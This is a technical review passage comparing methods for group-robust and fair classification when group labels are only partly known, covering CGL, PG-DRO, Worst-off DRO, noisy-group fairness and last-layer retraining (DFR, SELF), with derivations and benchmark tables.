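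The bound requires very accurate probabilities for rare groups. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training set, so $r/q$ is about $117r$, and an error of one percentage point in the probabilities makes the ratio exceed 1. Sohoni and colleagues did not test the theorem, because in their experiments they assigned most-likely labels, using a predictor they had trained with Group DRO.

### Random labels for doubtful examples

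A partial alternative to using every most-likely label is to trust only the confident ones. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (Jung, Chun and Moon, 2021; presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022) proposed Confidence-based Group Label assignment (CGL). The method comes from fairness research, where the attribute is usually gender or ethnicity.

Jung and colleagues measure gaps in *equal opportunity*. For each class $y$, they compare how often the classifier is right for different attribute values and take the largest difference:

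$$\Delta(y) = \max_{a,a'} \big|\,P(\hat y = y \mid a, y) - P(\hat y = y \mid a', y)\,\big|$$

Their main score is the largest of these gaps over all classes, which is a different target from worst-group accuracy. A classifier with 60% accuracy in every group has a gap of zero, while one whose group accuracies range from 80% to 95% may have a gap of 15 points even though its worst-group accuracy is 20 points higher.

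CGL trains the group predictor on 80% of the annotated subset and uses the other 20% to choose a confidence threshold $\tau$. This threshold determines which labels CGL keeps, whereas SSA's thresholds determine what the predictor trains on. To separate correct predictions from wrong ones, CGL chooses the $\tau$ that maximizes the number of correct predictions with confidence above $\tau$ plus the number of wrong predictions with confidence at or below it.

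CGL gives each unannotated example its most likely attribute value if the group predictor's confidence exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise, it draws a value at random according to the attribute frequencies in the example's class, $P(a \mid y)$. Setting $\tau = 0$ would give ordinary pseudo-labelling, and $\tau = 1$ would make every pseudo-label random. Any fairness method that needs full annotation can then use the completed training set.

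The random label does not use the predictor's estimate for the example at all. In the example of 1,000 faces, 10% of the blond people are men, so if CGL rejected the 200 ambiguous faces it would label about 20 of them as men, not 60. Its purpose is to neutralize these examples. The effect of an input $x$ on the gap between two attribute values depends on

$$P(x \mid a{=}1, y) - P(x \mid a{=}0, y) = P(x \mid y)\left[\frac{P(a{=}1 \mid x,y)}{P(a{=}1 \mid y)} - \frac{P(a{=}0 \mid x,y)}{P(a{=}0 \mid y)}\right]$$

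If the label probabilities for $x$ equal the class frequencies, both fractions are 1 and the difference is zero. Proposition 2 in the paper extends this to a set of examples, showing that random group labels remove them from the fairness constraint. The examples still help the classifier learn the class. When Jung and colleagues instead dropped uncertain examples altogether, following a semi-supervised method called UPS, accuracy fell.

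Proposition 1 compares random labels with most-likely ones for an attribute with two values. If $a = 1$ is the more likely value, labelling $x$ accordingly turns the bracket into $1/P(a{=}1 \mid y)$, while a random label turns it into zero. Zero is closer to the truth whenever

$$P(a{=}1 \mid x, y) < \frac{1 + P(a{=}1 \mid y)}{2}$$

For "woman" in the example, the right-hand side is $(1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95$, so a random label is better for the ambiguous faces. The true value of the bracket is $0.7/0.9 - 0.3/0.1 \approx -2.2$. The label "woman" gives 1.1, an error of 3.3, and a random label gives 0, an error of 2.2. Using the probabilities themselves would give no error, so this calculation favours soft membership over CGL, as well as CGL over most-likely labels.

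Proposition 1 concerns single examples and, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, is not equivalent to a statement about the whole gap. It also doesn't justify the threshold that CGL uses. A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, 70% of its predictions with confidence 0.7 are correct. With two attribute values, confidence is never below 0.5, so a calibrated predictor is right at least as often as it is wrong at every level of confidence. CGL's rule would therefore accept every prediction from a calibrated predictor, including "woman" for all 200 ambiguous faces, although Proposition 1 favours random labels for them.

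With two group values, then, CGL should differ from ordinary pseudo-labelling only by chance or where the predictor is badly overconfident. With four values, confidence can be as low as 0.25, so the rule has more low-confidence predictions to reject.

The clearest gain came on UTKFace, a dataset of more than 20,000 face photos. The task is to place each person in one of three age ranges, and the attribute is one of four ethnicities. CelebA and COMPAS each have two attribute values. COMPAS contains about 5,000 criminal records, the task is to predict reoffending, and the attribute is whether the defendant is Caucasian. The table gives the largest gap in percentage points when 10% of the training examples have attribute labels.

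| Dataset and fairness method | Annotated examples only | All random labels | Most-likely labels | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, MFD | 36.0 | 37.3 | 35.8 ± 4.5 | 27.3 ± 2.8 |
| UTKFace, FairHSIC | 42.0 | 36.5 | 33.5 ± 1.7 | 32.5 ± 2.7 |
| CelebA, MFD | 5.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 ± 1.4 | 7.2 ± 0.6 |
| CelebA, FairHSIC | 26.9 | 30.0 | 13.6 ± 0.8 | 17.2 ± 7.8 |
| COMPAS, MFD | 7.2 | 18.4 | 15.6 ± 2.7 | 13.6 ± 4.2 |
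| COMPAS, FairHSIC | 9.4 | 15.0 | 16.5 ± 2.7 | 14.4 ± 3.1 |

MFD penalizes differences between the internal representations of people with different attribute values, and FairHSIC penalizes statistical dependence between the representations and the attribute. On UTKFace with MFD, CGL brought the gap close to the 24.0 obtained with full annotation and raised accuracy to 82.2%, from 79.2% with most-likely labels. The gap shrank by only 1.0 points with FairHSIC and 2.5 points with the reweighting method LBC.

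On CelebA, CGL had a smaller gap than most-likely labels for MFD and LBC at every annotation level from 25% down to 1%, but a larger gap for FairHSIC at three of the four levels. Each figure is an average of two runs. FairHSIC's gap with full annotation was 20.6, larger than its gap with most of the pseudo-labels. On COMPAS, CGL's advantage at the 10% level was about two points, less than the spread between runs. Training on the annotated records alone gave smaller gaps there, but with FairHSIC its accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 63.6% for CGL.

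CGL's labels on UTKFace were less accurate than the most-likely labels (75.2% against 77.7% with a tenth of the photos annotated), but the MFD classifier trained on them was fairer. Jung and colleagues also tried an idealized predictor that was wrong on as many photos, but with its wrong labels replaced by random ones. CGL did about as well as this predictor, and both gave much smaller gaps than the most-likely labels. The number of wrong labels evidently matters less than whether they follow a pattern.

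CGL can also extend a training set with data from another dataset. Jung and colleagues trained a group predictor on the fully annotated UTKFace training set and used it to label 73,377 photos from FairFace, for which they kept only the ages. Adding these photos reduced MFD's largest gap from 25.0 to 19.5 and raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 84.4%. Much of this improvement may come from having more photos, since adding them to ordinary training, with no fairness method, reduced the gap from 39.0 to 24.0. Jung and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with most-likely labels, so the contribution of the random labels is unknown.

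More recent evidence supports withholding doubtful labels. *FairSplit* (2026) tests its own fairness method on a task built from CelebA, with some of the attribute labels removed or flipped. The measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in how often the classifier gives the positive answer. Ordinary training had a gap of 52.8. With the method, the gap was 28.0 when 30% of the attribute labels were removed and 28.3 when only 10% were flipped. When 30% were flipped, the method no longer reduced the gap.

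A wrong label was therefore about as harmful as three missing ones. On those figures, withholding a batch of labels would help if more than about a third were wrong. The flips were random, though, and a predictor's systematic errors could do more harm.

### Partial membership in several groups

Ghosal and Li's PG-DRO (*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, AAAI 2023) puts the group probabilities directly into the Group DRO objective. They designed it partly for photos in which the attribute itself is mixed, so that no single label is right even if a person assigns it. One example is a Waterbirds photo whose background has both a shore and open water.

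Let $\hat p(a \mid x_i)$ be the predicted probability that example $i$ has attribute value $a$. For a group $g = (y, a)$, the membership $Q_{ig}$ equals $\hat p(a \mid x_i)$ if the example belongs to class $y$ and zero otherwise. PG-DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{ig}$$

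Each example contributes to the average loss of every group it might belong to, in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group. The sum of these probabilities over the examples, $\tilde n_g$, is the expected size of group $g$. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is exactly that of Group DRO with the size correction of Sagawa and colleagues.

In the example, the expected size of the men's group is 100. Assigning each face its most likely label would reduce the size to 40 and make the size correction $C/\sqrt{\tilde n_g}$ about 1.6 times as large. Keeping the probabilities also gives ambiguous faces more influence. If men and women have equal weight in the objective, the loss on an ambiguous face is multiplied by $0.3/100 + 0.7/900 \approx 0.0038$, mostly because of its partial membership in the small men's group. If the face were counted only as a woman, in a group of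 960, the factor would be about 0.0010.

Ghosal and Li estimate the probabilities by training a predictor on the annotated subset alone. The predictor takes only the input, not the class, and they sample the annotated examples with weights based on their frequency. The next table compares worst-group accuracy on the four benchmarks when the annotated subset is the full validation split. The SSA scores come from Nam and colleagues, and the Group DRO scores are those Ghosal and Li report for training with all true labels.

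| Dataset | SSA | PG-DRO | Group DRO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.0% | 91.0 ± 0.6% | 90.7 ± 0.9% |
| CelebA | 89.8% | 90.0 ± 0.9% | 88.7 ± 1.5% |
| MultiNLI | 76.6% | 78.9 ± 0.9% | 77.5 ± 1.2% |
| CivilComments | 69.9% | 73.6 ± 1.8% | 69.1 ± 0.8% |

With only 5% of the validation split, PG-DRO scored 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA, between two and three points above SSA.

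SSA and PG-DRO train their predictors differently, so a fairer test of soft membership keeps the predictor the same. Ghosal and Li ran Group DRO on the most likely labels from their own predictor and got 88.0% on Waterbirds and 88.6% on CelebA, compared with 91.0% and 90.0% with soft membership. With 5% of the split, the advantage was about two points on both datasets. Soft membership also did at least as well as the most likely labels with predictors trained in other ways.

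These comparisons are the best direct evidence for keeping the uncertainty, but the gains are small enough for tuning to matter. Ghosal and Li tried values of $C$ from 0 to 5, and on Waterbirds the best value gave 5.1 points more than $C = 0$, which exceeds the three points they attribute to soft membership. They do not say whether they ran the same search for Group DRO with most-likely labels.

It is also odd that PG-DRO beats Group DRO with true labels, because by the Bayes' rule argument, correct probabilities reproduce the true group losses and cannot improve on them. A real advantage would need another source, such as photos whose official label is doubtful, a smoothing effect, or better tuning. The difference is at most about one and a half points on three of the four datasets.

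Ghosal and Li also built a synthetic dataset to show how soft membership changes what the classifier learns. It has 4,000 training points with a class $y$ and an attribute $e$, each equal to $-1$ or $1$, and the two agree for 95% of the points. Each point has a genuine feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 0.5, and a spurious feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $e$ and variance 0.05. The sign of the spurious feature alone gives the right class for 95% of the training points, compared with about 92% for the genuine feature, so ordinary training favours the spurious feature.

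A small network, trained on 100 annotated points to predict the attribute, produced both most-likely and soft labels for the whole training set. The network was unsure about many minority points, and its most likely label was wrong for some of them. The classifier trained with the soft labels relied more on the genuine feature and had a higher worst-group accuracy than the one trained with the most likely labels.

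This result does not depend on the attribute being ambiguous. The two attribute values are so far apart in the second feature that an ideal predictor would mislabel only about four points in a million. Nearly all the correct probabilities are therefore close to 0 or 1, and the predictor was uncertain only because it was trained on few minority points. The experiment shows that soft membership can limit the damage from a poorly trained predictor, even though the condition in Theorem 3 does not hold.

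### Whether the probabilities are correct

The theoretical case for soft membership requires correct probabilities, but common ways of training group predictors make them wrong. A random sample contains few minority examples, so researchers often oversample them or give them more weight. This helps the predictor find the minority group, but its probabilities then reflect the adjusted group proportions rather than the real ones.

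Suppose that attribute values $a$ and $b$ have frequencies $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ within a class, but that training draws them with frequencies $s_a$ and $s_b$. The predictor then learns the odds

$$\frac{p'(a \mid x, y)}{p'(b \mid x, y)} = \frac{p(a \mid x, y)}{p(b \mid x, y)} \times \frac{s_a / s_b}{\pi_a / \pi_b}$$

where $p$ is the correct probability. In the example, 10% of the blond people are men. If training draws blond men and blond women equally often, the odds of "man" are nine times too high, and a face with a correct probability of 0.3 gets 0.79. The 200 ambiguous faces then add about 159 to the men's group instead of 60. Dividing the odds by nine would undo the shift, provided that the sampling weights are known.

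Ghosal and Li describe no such correction and report no measure of calibration. They also do not specify whether their weights balance the four groups or only the two attribute values. On CelebA, balancing men and women overall would matter little because men are 42% of the training set, but balancing the four groups would matter a great deal. *FairNet* (2025), which uses attribute detectors to decide when to correct a classifier, also considers a weighted loss when the minority group is rare among the annotated examples. The alternative it considers is a focal loss, which concentrates on hard examples and can also distort the probabilities.

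The annotated subset can cause the same problem without any reweighting. In the Waterbirds validation split, half of the waterbirds are on land, but in the training set only 56 of 1,113 are. If a waterbird's background fits land and water equally well, a predictor that is perfectly calibrated on the validation split gives land a probability of 0.5, while the correct value for the training set is about 0.05. PG-DRO trains its predictor on this split and still does well, so its Waterbirds result does not confirm the Bayes' rule argument.

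If an overconfident group predictor pushes nearly every probability towards 0 or 1, soft membership becomes almost the same as picking the most likely label. In their UTKFace experiments, Jung and colleagues found that more than 65% of the group predictor's outputs had a confidence above 0.9, and they note that they used none of the usual training techniques for improving calibration.

Soft membership is especially vulnerable to small errors on easy examples. Suppose the predictor gives each of the 760 clearly recognizable women in the example a 0.05 probability of being a man. Their most-likely labels would not change, but soft membership would add 38 to a men's group whose correct size is 100. Such errors from large groups matter more for rarer groups.

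Calibration is hard to check because group labels are scarce. It has to hold within each class, because a predictor could underestimate the probability of being male for blond people, overestimate it for everyone else, and still look calibrated overall. But 5% of CelebA's validation split contains only 8 blond men, far too few to tell whether 30% of the blond people given a 0.3 probability of being male are men.

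Even a calibrated predictor may not be good enough. One that gave every blond person in CelebA a 5.7% probability of being a man would be calibrated within that class, since 5.7% of them are men. But PG-DRO would compute the same average loss for both blond groups, and so would not detect that the classifier does worse on one of them. Theorem 3 rules this out by requiring the right probability for each photo, not just the right frequency among photos with the same score.

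The same difficulty arises in fairness audits, where analysts estimate a person's ethnicity from information such as where they live. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) showed that assigning people to their most likely group produces errors related to the outcome, which biases the estimated disparity. It also derived a bias for estimates that weight people by their group probabilities. Suppose 30% of the people in a district belong to a minority and are less likely to get loans than their neighbours. The probability of 0.3 is correct, but weighting by it assigns both groups the district's average loan rate and hides the difference.

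A group predictor for photos is in a better position because it takes the same input as the final classifier. It still has to use everything in the photo that separates men from women and affects the loss. It also needs the class, which BARACK's predictor takes as an input and those of CGL and PG-DRO do not.

Some recent work adjusts the group memberships to suit the final classifier, without requiring them to be correct probabilities. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) keep PG-DRO's objective but train the group predictor and the final classifier together. An inner step fits the classifier's last layer to the unannotated data with soft groups. An outer step updates the group predictor and the rest of the network to reduce the worst-group loss on annotated validation examples.

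A penalty keeps the predicted share of each group close to its share among the annotated training examples. The penalty would be zero even for a predictor that gave everyone in a class the same probabilities, so it does not enforce accuracy on individual examples. Shen and colleagues consider high accuracy unnecessary here. They tried penalizing wrong group predictions instead and got similar results. In this approach, a membership is a training weight and no longer an estimate of how likely a person is to belong to a group.

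Other recent work uses uncertainty differently or finds less benefit in soft groups. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses a model's uncertainty to detect spurious correlations without any group annotations, so it has no group probabilities to calibrate. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reweights the training data using gender labels from a pretrained detector. The reweighting reduced one measure of the gap between men and women by 29% relative to ordinary training, and it balanced fairness and accuracy better than a method listed as PGDRO, apparently Ghosal and Li's.

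A more cautious option is to use only the predictor's overall error rate. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study how biased a classifier's predicted probabilities are within a group when only a predicted version of the group is available. For a classifier $f$, an outcome $Y$ of 0 or 1 and a group indicator $g$, they define the bias as $|\mathbb{E}[g\,(f - Y)]|$ and prove that

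$$\text{bias on the true group} \;\le\; \text{bias on the predicted group} + \min\!\big(e, \sqrt{e \cdot \text{MSE}}\big)$$

where $e$ is the share of people for whom the predicted membership is wrong and MSE is the classifier's mean squared error. Everything on the right can be measured, and adjusting the classifier to remove its bias on the predicted groups lowers the bound.

The guarantee is weak for very small groups. The bias is an average over the whole population, so it can never exceed the group's share, which is 0.85% for CelebA's blond men. If the predictor assigns even 1% of people to the wrong group, the bound for blond men is no tighter than this limit unless the classifier's own squared error is below about 0.7%.

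## The case against propagating group labels

Most-likely labels and soft membership both rely on a model that guesses the group of every unannotated example. Some researchers prefer to avoid guessing because it can be intrusive when the examples are people, and because training on one guessed labelling gives no guarantee about the true groups. Others argue that a classifier may benefit more from the annotations if it trains on them directly.

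### Guessing what people chose not to reveal

People sometimes deliberately withhold their gender or ethnicity, but a group predictor guesses it anyway. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues argue that such a guess violates the person's privacy, misdescribes them if it is wrong, and creates labels that someone could misuse. They therefore avoid pseudo-labels altogether.

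They also have a statistical objection, which applies to photos of birds as well as people. Group DRO with pseudo-labels minimizes the loss of the worst predicted group, which can be lower than the loss of the worst true group. If the predictor labels the hardest blond men to classify as women, Group DRO gives the predicted group of blond men little weight, and the problem can't be detected from the training loss.

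Lokhande and colleagues' alternative, Worst-off DRO, trains against the worst labelling that is consistent with the known labels and the known group frequencies. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$, $Q_{ig}$ the share of example $i$ assigned to group $g$, and $q_g$ the weight of group $g$, with the weights summing to one. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_{g} q_g \, \frac{\sum_i Q_{ig}\, \ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i Q_{ig}}$$

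Without the maximum over $Q$, this would be Group DRO. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every assignment that meets three conditions:

$$\sum_g Q_{ig} = 1,\; Q_{ig} \ge 0; \qquad Q_{i g_i} = 1 \text{ if } i \text{ is annotated}; \qquad \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{ig} - \bar p_g\Big| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } g$$

Each example is divided among the groups, annotated examples keep their true group, and each group's total share stays within $\epsilon$ of an estimate $\bar p_g$.

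Lemma 1 in the paper states that if $\mathcal{C}$ contains the true labelling, the minimum of the Worst-off DRO objective is at least as high as that of Group DRO with the true labels. This holds because, for any classifier and any group weights, the maximum over $\mathcal{C}$ is at least the value at the true labelling, and maximizing over $q$ and then minimizing over $\theta$ preserves the inequality. A low Worst-off DRO loss therefore guarantees a low loss on every true group.

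The other two lemmas give the probability that $\mathcal{C}$ contains the true labelling. If the $\bar p_g$ are the exact population frequencies, Lemma 2 puts it at

$$1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$$

or more. If the frequencies come from $K$ annotated examples, Lemma 3 allows a total slack of $\delta + \epsilon$ and gives

$$1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2} - 2e^{-2K\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ covers the error in estimating the frequencies. Both results follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency strays from the true one. The proofs apply it to a single group, and covering all $M$ groups at once multiplies the subtracted terms by $M$. Lemma 3 also assumes that the group labels are missing completely at random.

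### How the worst labelling treats hard examples

In a hypothetical set of ten blond faces, two are known to show men, but nobody knows which two. The classifier has a loss of 2.0 on face A, 1.2 on face B and 0.1 on each of the other eight. Men and women each have a group weight of 0.5.

A face assigned to the men has its loss multiplied by $0.5/2 = 0.25$, and a face assigned to the women by $0.5/8 \approx 0.06$. Each unit of loss therefore counts four times as much in the men's group. The worst labelling fills that group with the two hardest faces, A and B, which makes the average loss 1.6 among the men and 0.1 among the women. In general, the multiplier for group $g$ is $q_g/(N\bar p_g)$, so the worst labelling puts hard examples in groups that are rare and have a high weight.

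Now suppose A is a man, B is a woman in a badly lit photo, and the second man is one of the easy faces. The true averages are 1.05 for men and about 0.24 for women. The objective is 0.85 under the worst labelling and 0.64 under the true one, as Lemma 1 requires. If a person had annotated B as a woman, B could no longer be counted as a man in the worst labelling, and the two values would be equal. Without the limit on group frequencies, the men's group could shrink to face A alone, with an average loss of 2.0.

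Training alternates between three updates. First, a standard solver finds the worst assignment $Q$ for the current losses and group weights. Lokhande and colleagues make this problem linear by replacing the group size in the denominator with its expected value, $N\bar p_g$. The second update is a gradient step on the classifier, and the third increases each group weight exponentially with the group's average loss, as in Group DRO. Training takes a single run, so there is no first model whose mistakes could carry over to a second.

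The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA, handwritten digits in two colours and the Adult census data. The task in Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups combine race and sex. About 5% of the training examples had group annotations in CelebA, and about a tenth did in each of the other three datasets. The table shows accuracy on the minority group.

| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Adult | CelebA |
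|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 13% | 68% | 45% |
| Training on high-loss examples only | 65% | 10% | 68% | 39% |
| Group DRO, annotated examples only | 44% | 36% | 67% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 39% | 71% | 49% |
| Group DRO, all true labels | 83% | 50% | 82% | 80% |

Worst-off DRO's gains are modest. It matched or beat every method that lacked full annotation, and its average accuracy stayed within two points of ERM's. But on Waterbirds it only equalled a method that uses no group labels, and on CelebA it beat ERM by four points, with standard deviations of two to three points.

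### A guarantee that may be too loose

Sohoni and colleagues reply in *BARACK* that refusing to estimate the missing labels greatly lowers worst-group accuracy, possibly because the upper bound is loose. Comparisons with full annotation support them. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Worst-off DRO scored 18 and 31 points below Group DRO trained with all the true group labels. BARACK, with 32 annotated photos per group for training and as many for validation, scored 1.3 and 5.5 points below its own fully annotated version.

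Part of the difference comes from the set-up. Lokhande and colleagues took the five settings with the best overall accuracy and then chose the one with the highest minority accuracy. Liu and colleagues had found that tuning JTT for average accuracy halved its worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Even with all true labels, Lokhande and colleagues' Group DRO reached only 80% on CelebA, about nine points below the figures in most other papers.

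The constraint set is also likely to make the bound loose. With the 508 annotated photos of the Waterbirds experiment, Lemma 3 requires a slack $\delta$ of about six percentage points for 95% confidence in a single group. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so this slack hardly restricts their number. With 8,030 annotated CelebA photos, the slack is still 1.5 points, which exceeds the 0.85% share of blond men. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic for rare groups, so a sharper one would help. Knowing the exact group frequencies in the training set would remove the problem.

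The settings that worked best in practice were much tighter. On Waterbirds, accuracy was similar for all values of $\epsilon$ up to 0.01 and fell for larger ones. The published solver also applies the frequency limits to one batch at a time. In a batch of 128 photos, the true number of landbirds on land typically varies by about five photos, or four percentage points, so the true labelling of a batch usually violates the one-point limit set by $\epsilon = 0.01$. The guarantee in Lemma 1 then doesn't cover the loss the algorithm minimizes.

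The bound is looser than it needs to be because $\mathcal{C}$, as written, ignores the class labels, which are known for every example. The worst labelling can therefore put a landbird in a waterbird group. Ruling this out would tighten the bound without guessing the background.

Worst-off DRO has only a partial privacy advantage, because it still sorts people into groups by their loss during training. High loss is a rough sign of minority membership, which is why JTT upweights misclassified examples. The privacy objection is that a trained predictor guesses membership far more accurately. But a developer can delete those guesses after training, since the final classifier takes only the photo as input.

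### Allowing for errors in the guessed groups

Guessed group labels can support a fairness guarantee if their error rate is known. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that must meet a fairness condition in every group, such as identifying at least a given share of the actual positives, in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*. They write the condition for group $j$ as $g_j(\theta) \le 0$, where $g_j$ is the group's average of a measure that differs by at most 1 between any two people.

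Suppose a classifier meets the condition on the noisy groups. Their Theorem 1 states that its violation on true group $j$ is at most $\gamma_j$, where $\gamma_j$ bounds the total variation distance between the people in the true group and those in the noisy one. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two groups can give to any event. If the true and noisy groups are also equally large, Lemma 1 in that paper shows that the distance is no greater than

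$$P(\hat G \ne j \mid G = j)$$

where $G$ is the true group and $\hat G$ the noisy one. This is one minus the recall for the group. With 5% of CelebA's validation split, SSA's predictor had a recall of about 76% for blond men. For a predicted group of the right size, the theorem would allow accuracy on the true blond men to be 24 points lower than on the predicted ones. The actual loss from using so few annotations was about three points, so the theorem is far more pessimistic than the experiment.

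Wang and colleagues then propose two methods that aim to meet the condition on the true groups. The first enforces it for every distribution within distance $\gamma_j$ of the noisy group:

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde p_j:\, TV(\tilde p_j, \hat p_j) \le \gamma_j} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p_j}[h(\theta, X, Y)] \le 0 \;\text{ for every } j$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary training loss, $h$ the fairness measure for one person, and $\hat p_j$ the distribution of people in noisy group $j$. The true group lies within that distance, so any classifier that satisfies the constraint is fair to that group. The method uses only the number of people in the wrong group, so the constraint has to hold for the worst mix of people that this number permits.

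The second method uses soft assignments based on a small dataset with both true and noisy labels, from which it estimates what share of each noisy group belongs to each true group. Suppose 80% of the applicants recorded as university graduates really are graduates, and a model predicts default for half of these recorded graduates. The real graduates could make up 100% of the predicted defaulters and 60% of the others, or the reverse, or anything in between. The method enforces the condition for the worst of these possibilities. PG-DRO, by contrast, uses a single probability for each person and does not protect against errors in it.

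Wang and colleagues tested both robust methods on the Adult data with three racial groups and on credit-card records from Taiwan with three levels of education. They moved between 10% and 50% of the people to another group at random. When they trusted the noisy groups, violations of the conditions on the true groups grew with the noise, but the error rate stayed close to that of a model trained with the true groups. Both robust methods met the conditions on average at every noise level, but they made more classification errors, especially the first method.

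These methods could be added to a group predictor, because the true labels in the annotated subset can be used to estimate the predictor's errors. They address the objection that guessed labels come with no guarantee, but not the privacy objection. They also target fairness conditions rather than worst-group accuracy. Random noise is an easier test than the mistakes of a predictor that uses the same shortcut as the classifier.

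### Retraining only the last layer

Predicting the missing groups may also be unnecessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that an ERM network usually learns the features that define the class, even when its predictions rely mostly on the background. The problem is in the last layer, which gives the background too much weight when it combines the features into a prediction.

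In one test, networks were trained on Waterbirds and then evaluated on test photos whose backgrounds had been replaced with plain grey. A network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal photos scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the normal photos and 94% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

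A harder test combined two pictures in one image. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which predicted the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The bottom half defined the class and showed a more complicated digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck, depending on the version. When the top half always matched the class, the network relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal features could still identify the bottom half well for digits and clothing, but it failed for cars and trucks, where the difference in difficulty was greatest. When the top half matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, this classifier came close to the best possible accuracy in all three versions.

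Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns this finding into a method. It trains an ordinary ERM network on the whole training set, which requires only class labels, then discards the last layer and trains a new one on annotated examples. If $z(x)$ is the vector of features that the network computes for input $x$, the new layer has weights $W$ and offsets $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{i \in \hat D} -\log p_{W,b}\big(y_i \mid z(x_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1$$

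The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The set $\hat D$ contains the same number of examples from each group, so the background no longer predicts the class. Kirichenko and colleagues keep every annotated example of the smallest group and draw the same number from each other group, which gives 532 photos for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. They repeat this with ten random draws and average the resulting weights.

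DFR and SSA both use the group annotations of the full validation split. Kirichenko and colleagues took SSA's scores from its original paper and ran DFR five times.

| Dataset | Worst-group: SSA | Worst-group: DFR | Average: SSA | Average: DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.0 ± 0.6% | 92.9 ± 0.2% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 89.8 ± 1.3% | 88.3 ± 1.1% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 76.6 ± 0.7% | 74.7 ± 0.7% | 79.9% | 82.1% |
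| CivilComments | 69.9 ± 2.0% | 70.1 ± 0.8% | 88.2% | 87.2% |

Neither method is better overall, but DFR needs far less computation. SSA trains three extra networks and then runs Group DRO, while DFR fits one layer and has one setting to tune, $\lambda$. Once the features have been computed, fitting the layer takes minutes, even for 1.2 million images.

DFR beats SSA most clearly on Waterbirds, probably largely because of how the benchmark is split. DFR trains its last layer on the validation split, which contains many waterbirds on land, while SSA trains its final classifier only on the training set. On CelebA, where the validation split is as skewed as the training set, SSA was slightly ahead.

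### Last-layer retraining with fewer annotations

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked how much DFR's success depends on group labels. They retrained the last layer in several ways on half of the validation split. The table gives worst-group accuracy for these methods, including their own version of DFR.

| Last-layer training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
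|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Equal groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The CivilComments scores are higher than SSA's and Kirichenko and colleagues' because LaBonte and colleagues used four groups instead of the sixteen overlapping ones.

On Waterbirds, retraining with no balancing reached 88.0%, and balancing the classes was enough to match DFR. These results came from the even mix of backgrounds in the validation split, so DFR's lead over SSA on Waterbirds is weak evidence about the best use of group labels. On CelebA, which is more informative, balancing the classes gave 73.7%, and balancing the groups added 13 points.

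The retraining set doesn't need many minority examples. LaBonte and colleagues started from a set with equal groups and replaced part of the minority group with majority examples of the same class. Keeping a quarter of the original minority examples gave, on average, 67% of the full improvement over ERM. For CelebA, that meant 23 blond men and 161 blond women in a set of 368 photos. Much of the improvement on CelebA and CivilComments came from balancing the classes, which needs no group labels.

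The row labelled SELF refers to selective last-layer finetuning, which looks for useful examples without knowing their groups. It compares the finished ERM network with a copy saved early in training and selects the examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. A person then labels the class of each selected example, sometimes for as few as 20 examples, and the last layer is trained a little further on them. Networks tend to learn simple patterns such as the background early in training, so when the two networks' predictions differ on a photo, the background is often misleading.

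Disagreement can help even when the early network is less biased than the final one. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy falls during training, which undermines methods like JTT that treat the early network's errors as a sign of minority membership. A version of SELF based on those errors scored 65.8% there, compared with 79.1% for disagreement. Choosing examples at random also did surprisingly well on CelebA, averaging 80.2% against 83.9% for disagreement, although its results varied much more between runs.

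SELF still uses group labels to choose its settings. SSA, which also trains on them, scored higher on CelebA with only 5% of the validation split. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise advise against using group labels only for tuning, but they prefer to use them to retrain the last layer.
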